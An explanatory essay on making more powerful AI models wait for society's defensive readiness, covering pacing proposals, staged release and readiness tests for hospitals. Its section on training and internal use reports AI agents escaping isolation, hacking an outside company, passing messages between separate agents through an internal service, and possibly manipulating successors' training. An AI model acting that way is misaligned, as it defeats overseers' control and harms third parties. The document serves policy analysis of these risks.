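# Societal and Defensive Readiness as a Criterion for Permitting More Powerful AI Models

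## What it means to make AI progress wait for the world's preparedness

Rules for advanced AI mostly concern what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how carefully its developer guards it. A smaller group of proposals adds a readiness criterion, which is a condition about the world outside the model. Under these proposals, a developer could move to a more powerful model only once cyber defences, disease surveillance, public institutions and emergency response had reached some stated level.

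The proposals apply to frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The term has no fixed technical meaning because that level keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses "frontier AI" in much the same way, for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

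Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so lawmakers who want to act early often use training compute as a criterion. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. More compute generally yields a more capable model, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

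Compute is still only a rough proxy for capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. As methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of capability therefore falls below any fixed threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that gains increasingly come from work done after the initial training, such as letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, but it is of little use for judging how dangerous any one of them is.

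The closer look happens at a gate, a decision point where a developer may escalate (train, use or release a more powerful model) only if stated criteria are met. Someone must also have the authority to refuse.

### Criteria about the model and criteria about the world

Most existing gates are set by the companies themselves, and their criteria concern the model or its developer. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Eleven promise to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, and eight name conditions under which they would stop development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness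 Framework*, for example, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field may not be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development as well. The company's model Astra became the first to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026, and stronger safeguards followed.

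These thresholds refer to the outside world but treat it as fixed. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can break into many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, regardless of how many of the world's systems are well protected. OpenAI's "High" level for biology compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, even if vaccines or disease surveillance have changed since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes a little closer to considering readiness. For models that could stand in for scarce experts on new biological weapons, the company plans to write recommendations on early detection and response and share them with policymakers. These may well improve the world's defences, but the entry does not require any particular level of detection or response to be in place first.

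Tests of a model don't measure how quickly a society can defend against it. Suppose a new model can turn any newly published software flaw into a working attack within one day. If hospitals install the repair (the "patch") within five days in country A and ninety days in country B, attackers have four days to exploit each flaw in A and 89 days in B. Every test of the model would still give the same result in both countries.

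The risk is very different in A and B. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose an exposed hospital has a 1% chance of a successful break-in each day. Over *d* days of exposure, the probability of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99<sup>*d*</sup>, or about 4% in A and 59% in B. Suppose also that A's hospitals keep offline backups and lose two days of normal work to an attack, while B's lose three weeks. The expected loss per flaw is then about 0.08 days of work for a hospital in A and 12.4 days for one in B. B's loss is more than 150 times as large because slow patching raises the likelihood of a break-in and the lack of backups raises its severity.

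These numbers are invented, and real attackers do not strike at a constant rate, but the example also shows how the model affects risk. If a weaker model needed sixty days to produce the attack, A's hospitals would face no exposure and B's would face thirty days, or a 26% chance of a break-in. Risk depends on both the model and the setting, so a regulator could lower it by holding back the model or by speeding up the patches. Under a readiness criterion, the regulator would hold back the stronger model until the patches come faster.

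### Adaptation, resilience and the offence–defence balance

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They trace that harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation covers the last three steps, while measures on the first two change which capabilities exist or who has them. For a hospital at risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, prosecuting criminal gangs makes an attack less likely, patching software stops an attack from becoming a break-in, and backups keep a break-in from becoming a shutdown. Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to preparing for a warmer climate, which is a separate task from cutting emissions. They urge more of it because controlling models becomes harder as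 more developers can build them.

The chapter on societal resilience in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the ability of social systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt, which the *Report* treats as one of resilience's four functions. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock in advance, as when DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, as when a hospital isolates its infected machines and runs on spare ones. Stockpiled vaccines and offline backups help with recovery. Adaptation changes the system afterwards so that the next shock does less damage.

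Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to be uneven and largely untested. Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness against harms from AI, and the examples they list come from threats that did not involve AI. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that building resilience reduces vulnerability and improves recovery, which gives some reason, by analogy, to expect the same for AI. The analogy is weakest for attacks that move faster than those existing defences were developed to handle.

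Funding for resilience is also small. Bengio and colleagues cite a $2 million resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and seed grants of up to £4 million in total from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but to several causes, of which AI resilience is one. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues argue that each party has reason to underinvest in resilience because its benefits spread across everyone and AI developers bear only part of the harm when things go wrong.

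Certifying readiness one sector at a time is complicated because sectors depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backup systems may depend on a water company that has none.

The *Report* makes no policy recommendations and does not propose that AI development should wait for resilience. Bengio went somewhat further in July 2026 as co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, saying that capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He also chaired the *Report*, so his statement is not fully independent of it. Thin, unproven defences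 are the reason someone might want a readiness criterion, but they also make one hard to write, since a regulator cannot easily name a sufficient level of defence when nobody has shown which defences work. Researchers have begun to work on that problem, for instance with the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, a proposed set of indicators.

The offence–defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field. A model that finds software flaws helps both, since defenders can repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give cyber defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that description. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side has the advantage overall, but for biology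 they cite a study suggesting that attackers already have it and that AI may increase it. The hospital example suggests that a capability is unlikely to favour the same side everywhere, because the side that acts first on a newly found flaw benefits, and defenders more often act first in country A.

### Permission to train, to use internally and to release

"Allowing a more powerful model" can mean letting a developer train it, use it internally for real work, or release it to customers or the public. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a model to pass a safety review before moving to each next stage (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

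Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, comes mainly with release, because far more people can then use the model and some will try to get round its safeguards. The form of release affects how far a developer can correct a mistake. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can block users or withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights, motivated users can strip out the safeguards and no one can recall every copy.

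Theft can bring the same danger earlier, because someone may steal the weights as soon as training has produced them and then have the model without the safeguards of a commercial product. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case as of December 2025, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers and that some of the protections needed would take years to build. The danger can also come from staff. Anthropic's policy asks developers of the most capable models to plan for malicious insiders, who may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

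Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, can happen without anyone intending harm. The conditions for it can arise during training. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that a model at that stage may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as its developer intends.

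In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. The models had used an internal service for storing software components to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate, and had reached the internet through the same service. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. OpenAI regained control, so the July case does not meet the full definition, but it shows that a model can harm a third party before anyone has permission to release it.

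A smaller escape followed on 20 September, this time during a training task, when an agent used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

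A model gains access to more systems when its developer starts using it internally. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can access the internet, staff messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. Anthropic's policy raises the concern that models doing much of the work inside an AI company would have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe.

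Companies have started to set conditions for training as well as release. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). By late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of that kind. These conditions, too, concern the model rather than the world's preparedness.

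A readiness criterion that makes sense for releasing a model may do little to reduce the risks of training one. Faster patching in hospitals protects patients from criminals using a new AI tool, and it would also limit the damage from an attack by an escaped model. But it would not stop a model from secretly corrupting the training of its successor. The first defense against that is the developer's own containment and monitoring. An outside authority would also help if it learns of incidents quickly, has the expertise to investigate them and can order a halt.

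A readiness requirement that applies only to release still lets a developer use the model internally, where loss of control is the larger concern. And if the developer cannot protect the weights from a capable thief, defences against misuse need to be in place before training ends, because the finished model could be stolen at any time.

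## Who proposes readiness criteria and what forms they take

Many of the people who called for slower AI development in 2026 wanted society to have time to prepare, but few said how much preparation would be enough. Some want governments to be able to delay development if more time is needed. Others propose a fixed delay, releasing models to defenders first, a capability limit that rises as confidence grows, or a halt with conditions for resuming. Any of these proposals could make more powerful models conditional on readiness if it specified what must be ready, who decides, and what happens if it isn't ready. Most leave at least one of these unspecified, and the conditions they name usually concern the model's safety or the public's consent.

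### An option to buy time

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", which would let them improve security and oversight and deal with what the letter calls "emerging risks". For now, they ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, and they set no condition for when a slowdown should happen.

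Readiness could include both security measures and oversight, but the open letter's wording allows several readings. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes a critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares argues that "emerging risks" could mean today's models breaking into other companies or future machines replacing humanity. Better network security would help with the break-ins, but he doubts that it would restrain a machine that keeps improving itself. thezvi endorses the letter and considers the ambiguity deliberate, since it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, also by thezvi, quotes another commentator who called the list "a little vague" and wanted to use the time for much better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside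 a model. Someone can therefore fully support the letter without being interested in societal defenses such as faster software patching in hospitals.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic gave readiness as a reason, writing that the world needs tools for pacing "so society can prepare". OpenAI wrote only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it.

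After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that month that developers might have to pace AI to allow time "for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In computer security, hardening a system means closing off the ways into it. Altman's remark is close to a readiness criterion because it ties the pace of development to the state of the world's defences at each capability level. He did not say what defences would be sufficient or who would decide. In a September interview with Axios (2026), his reason for slowing releases was instead that companies' own controls needed to catch up with their models.

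In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company's models now do much of the work of building their successors. They want the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up", which makes societal readiness a reason to pause alongside alignment. They explain how a pause would work in more detail than the July letter does. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects it would join if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did too.

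Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't specify any of the three. Scientific American said Anthropic was short on specifics and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company genuinely wanted to slow down. Anthropic could have drawn a criterion from Favaro and Clark's essay, which reports that AI now finds serious software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A company could measure the backlog of unpatched flaws and promise to wait until it fell.

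*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), by a policy writer unaffiliated with any AI company, gives the clearest statement that pace should depend on readiness. It describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slowing down when more speed would overwhelm institutions. Leicht points out that cyber defenders might still be recovering from one model when an open copy of it appears, and that Congress can take longer to pass a bill than a company takes to produce the next generation of models. Other advocates define pacing without reference to readiness. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction, and their main aim is to reduce existential risk.

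Leicht acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to put pacing into practice. He sorts the options into input limits, which reduce the computing power spent on improving AI; safety gates, which developers must clear before going further; and speed limits, which cap how much progress developers can make at a time. Only safety gates require anyone to check whether a standard has been met, and the standards he has in mind are for safety. An input limit or a speed limit would give hospitals more time to install patches, but development would continue at the permitted rate even if hospitals installed none.

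### Buffers and waiting periods

A fixed delay is easier to enforce than a vague criterion because anyone can check whether it has passed. Some delay already exists without any rule. Copying a capability costs far less than developing it, so a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later, as Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available, which society can use to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, though she offers them as a sketch because she is not an expert in these fields.

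Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence lead time, which is how long defenders need after the first warning to put an adequate defence in place. Suppose free copies of a new hacking capability appear twelve months after the capability itself, but water companies need eighteen months to replace their vulnerable equipment. The companies would be exposed for six months. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide availability and by forecasting dangerous capabilities before they arrive. In this example, delaying the free copies by three months and forecasting the capability three months ahead would together close the gap.

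Toner wants only a limited delay. To keep a capability out of the wrong hands permanently, governments would have to monitor more and more people as it became cheaper to reproduce, which she thinks would be invasive and ineffective. She accepts that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several new threats arrive at once. In 2025, she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If buffers typically last a couple of years, most of this one has now passed.

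An adaptation buffer gives society a reason to prepare quickly, but it doesn't hold back more powerful models until society is ready. The buffer ends when cheap copies of a model become available, even if water companies have replaced only half of their equipment. Toner limits her argument to misuse and is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from an AI system that had escaped human control.

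Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a waiting period that developers would adopt voluntarily or the law would require. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The waiting period is Amodei's speed limit on AI that improves itself, one of his five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and pacing the frontier.

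These waits would delay superintelligence by less than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

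In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) would use a slowdown mainly to work on the models. He recalls that proposals to slow AI made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He believes today's models are worth studying, so a slowdown would let companies align and safeguard them while outside evaluators confirm the work. He also argues that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This is an argument for public consent, which citizens could give before society's defenses were ready, for example while hospitals were still running unpatched software.

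Amodei's other conditions also concern the developer. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, calls for outside testing of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In November, Anthropic delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

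### Release in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages, giving it to defenders before the public. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that excels at finding software flaws. Defender-first access is meant to give defenders time to prepare before wider release. The developer chooses who counts as a defender and usually decides when the next stage begins.

A staged release includes a readiness criterion if a stage ends when defenders have made specified preparations, rather than after a waiting period such as ninety days. For example, a company could wait to open its model to the public until the makers of critical software have repaired 95% of the serious flaws that the model found. Slow repairs would then delay the release, which would give the company a commercial reason to help with the repairs but also to count them generously, so someone outside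 the company should count them.

Staged release relies on the better model giving defenders enough of an advantage. Some people argue that it always will, because the newest AI can defend against attacks that use older AI. Toner thinks this defense works to some extent in some cases. A new model may find a flaw in a hospital's scanner within minutes, but the hospital still needs a technician to install the fix and a time when no patient needs the scanner.

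Open-weight release is a natural place for a readiness criterion because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. But the closest proposals specify only a length of time and would not make release depend on whether defenders had actually adapted. Toner values the current lag of months or years between the best private models and their open equivalents. She adds that many people who say they want to stop dangerous AI from spreading would, when pressed, settle for delaying open releases by a year or two so that defenders can adapt.

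### A ceiling that rises as confidence grows

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents such limits as a way to keep humanity in control of its own future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

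Landymore quotes Altman's statement that the limits can increase "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", which makes the proposal about people as well as models. People who can detect a cyberattack sooner, or audit a complicated system more thoroughly, can probably cope with a more powerful model. But Altman did not say which capabilities count, or whether they must grow among the public, regulators or only OpenAI's own safety staff. If only the staff's skills counted, the limits could rise while the rest of society was no better prepared.

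OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, scores how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8. Better predictions lower the score, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Inspectors could measure whether a model had fallen below that minimum, but they would have no matching score to show that people had become capable enough for the limit to be relaxed.

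OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a useful test of human control, but it would mostly take place inside the company. Constantin points out that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also wants society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which is again a matter of consent.

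### Conditions for restarting after a halt

The campaign group PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop the development of the largest general models, backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. PauseAI writes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that development should resume once there is a broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. Elsewhere on the same page, the group says development should resume once provably safe AI becomes possible. In the meantime, regulators could approve particular training runs if they were assured that the runs were safe.

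PauseAI chose to end a pause on a condition rather than after a fixed period, partly because of competition. If a pause expired on a set date, less careful companies could use it to catch up and then keep building unsafe models. The same reasoning favours a readiness criterion over a waiting period, since a country that did nothing to improve its defences would be just as exposed when the wait ended. PauseAI's own conditions, however, cover only safety and consent, and a finding that new models are safe would not show whether hospitals could withstand attacks using older ones.

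*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without the risk of human extinction from misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability, or misuse by malicious actors. Better alignment would address the extinction risk. Instability and misuse also depend on conditions outside the model, so stronger defences and better relations between states could count towards lifting the halt. The stated aim doesn't specify how strong those defences must be.

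Some campaigners would halt development first and decide about restarting later. They argue that people can agree to stop without agreeing on what they want from AI, and that a pause would give society time to improve how it makes collective decisions. Better collective decision-making would be a form of institutional readiness, but the campaigners have not made it a condition for resuming.

### What a complete criterion would need

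Altman in July, Anthropic in June, Toner and Leicht all cite society's readiness as a reason for delay. OpenAI's November proposal partly does so by referring to human capabilities, and the July letter can be read the same way. Amodei's autumn essays and PauseAI's restart terms are based instead on alignment, safeguards and consent. None of those who cite readiness specifies a level of defence that an inspector could check a country against.

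Officials have focused on the companies too. In a September 2026 statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged developers to agree on a common pacing framework and to work together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same month, concerns companies' internal controls and audits. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

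A testable readiness criterion would need to specify a domain, a threshold, a type of evidence, an assessor and an expiry date. A criterion for the hospitals in the earlier example might read as follows.

This criterion covers cyberattacks on hospitals and applies to any model that can turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack within one day. A developer may release such a model to the public in a country only if at least 95% of the country's hospitals install critical security updates within three days and can restore patient records and emergency care from offline backups within two days. Inspectors visit 93 randomly chosen hospitals without warning, check each one's update records for the past six months, and have staff restore a copy of the main systems from backup. The country passes if no more than one hospital fails. The national cybersecurity agency, which takes no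 money from AI developers, runs the inspections, publishes the results and decides within 60 days. Until the country passes, the developer may give the model only to defenders whom the agency has approved. A pass lasts twelve months but ends sooner if any developer reports a model that can produce such attacks within half a day.

The numbers are illustrative, but each needs a justification. If an attack takes one day to produce and the update takes three days to install, a hospital is exposed for two days. With a 1% chance of a break-in each day, as before, the risk per flaw is about 2%. A regulator who tolerated only 1% would have to require hospitals to install updates within two days.

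The sample size determines how often the inspectors will be wrong. If exactly 95% of hospitals met the standard, a random sample of 93 would pass, with no more than one failure, about 5% of the time, and less often if fewer hospitals met it. Such a strict test would also fail some well-prepared countries. Even if 99% of hospitals complied, the sample would contain two or more failures about 24% of the time, and the developer would have to wait for another inspection. A larger sample would reduce these mistakes but take longer to complete.

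This version suits models that stay on their developer's servers, where the developer can restrict access by country. Attackers anywhere can obtain open weights, so publishing them would expose hospitals in countries that failed the inspection or never held one.

The expiry clause exists because a pass certifies hospitals against a particular speed of attack. If a new model could produce the attack in half a day, hospitals that still took three days to update would each be exposed for two and a half days, and the chance of a break-in would rise to about 2.5%.

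## The argument for readiness criteria and the objections to it

A gate like the one for hospitals could keep a useful model from the public for months, so its supporters have to show that the wait is worth it. Their argument needs five premises:

1. The harm from a model depends on the setting as well as on the model.
2. Limits on capability weaken as training gets cheaper and copies spread.
3. Defenders can build adequate defences in useful time.
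4. If a gate delays a model, people will use the delay to build those defences.
5. The gate binds the actors who matter.

Someone could accept that settings matter, that limits weaken and that defences are feasible, and conclude only that governments should spend more on those defences. Holding back a model makes sense only if people use the delay to strengthen defences and attackers can't get around the restriction.

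### How much exposure a gate removes

Let *D* be the defence lead time, *L* the number of months until attackers get the capability, and *G* the number of months the gate adds to *L*. Count *D* and *L* from the same first warning. Attackers then have the capability while defences are still unfinished for this many months:

exposed time = max(0, *D* − (*L* + *G*))

The "max" keeps the result at zero when the defences are finished early. In the table, which uses invented numbers, defenders need 14 months and attackers would get the capability after 8.

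| Case | *D* | *L* | *G* | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| A six-month gate binds everyone | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| A rival outside the gate supplies attackers at month 8 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| The gate binds everyone but also keeps tools from defenders | 18 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| A rival supplies attackers and the gate keeps tools from defenders | 18 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

In the last case, the gate leaves people exposed four months longer than they would have been without it. A gate reduces exposure only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders.

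Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reaches a similar condition with a model in which each group finds a substitute for a withheld AI model at a random time. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of *λ* per year, its average wait is 1/*λ* years. If access also counts for less the later it comes, at a discount rate of *ρ* per year, the group's expected access is worth *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)) years. This value rises with *λ*, so withholding gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so access is worth 2.09 years to the attackers and 1.90 to the defenders. Releasing the model could still be worse, because it would also reach opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

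### Harm depends on the setting

Bernardi and colleagues show how the setting affects harm with the example of a criminal who uses a new general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. Someone develops the model, it becomes available, and the criminal uses it against the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider impact follows if the criminal sells the company's weapon designs to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

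Society can intervene before each of these five steps. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying" for the first two types of intervention, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or releasing it in stages.

The other three types are forms of adaptation. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, the manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can make punishment more likely. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to spot phishing and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. The manufacturer could keep some false designs on its servers so that a thief can't tell which ones work.

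The effects of these measures multiply. If avoidance halved the number of attacks, defence halved the share that succeeded and remedy halved the loss from each success, expected harm would fall to an eighth with no change to the model. But Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how well any of them works. Their framework shows that the setting can matter a great deal, though estimating how much requires evidence about particular threats.

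Some of that evidence comes from tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route in. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access. They did not repeat the test on a well-defended copy of the network, which would have shown how much the defences reduced the model's success.

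GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, provides a test outside the laboratory. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers it the first open model to match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of new harm and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files through a flaw in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit it. His experience also suggests that seeing little harm in the first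 month after a release is weak evidence that defences are holding.

Society's defenses may matter less as models improve. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates very roughly that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill 100,000 people a year in expectation. Its author thinks that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of this risk, but only until models can substantially help with research into new weapons.

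### Limits on capability weaken with time

As Toner warned, keeping a capability scarce permanently means monitoring more and more people. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A limit that applies only to the most advanced current models is easier to maintain because few developers can build them. But as that limit rises, dangerous capabilities that it covered a year earlier fall below it and spread.

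Safeguards have gaps. The French company Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could test their own, and Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers on request.

The price of using a given capability also falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) grouped models by their scores on a set of difficult science questions and tracked the cheapest models in each group. Prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7 in the lowest. These are prices for running models, which matter to an attacker who doesn't intend to train one.

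AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The two measures use different tests, so they don't settle whether the lag is still shrinking. But if *L* fell from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of AISI's earlier and later ranges, the defenders who need 14 months would be exposed for 8.5 months instead of 6.

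The lag between releases only approximates *L*. Some attackers will get the capability sooner, by stealing weights or buying access through intermediaries. Others will get it some time after the weights are public, because they lack the hardware to run them. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3.

A gate is a capability-modifying intervention, so it weakens along with the others. The argument for a readiness criterion applies when limits still work for some months and defenders need about that long to prepare. If limits failed at once, *G* would be zero and the gate would be useless, while limits that held forever would leave no need to prepare for the capability to spread. Bernardi and colleagues don't propose a readiness criterion, but they recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt.

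### Whether defences can be built in useful time

Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to Bernardi and colleagues' paper, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving changed how people drove. Smoking is a less encouraging precedent, since societies took decades to act after people widely understood the danger, which would be far too slow for an AI capability that spreads in months.

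Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. *D* is roughly the time one cycle takes. If an industry took two months to assess a threat, three to choose a response and nine to install it, *D* would be 14 months, and halving the first two stages would save only two and a half months.

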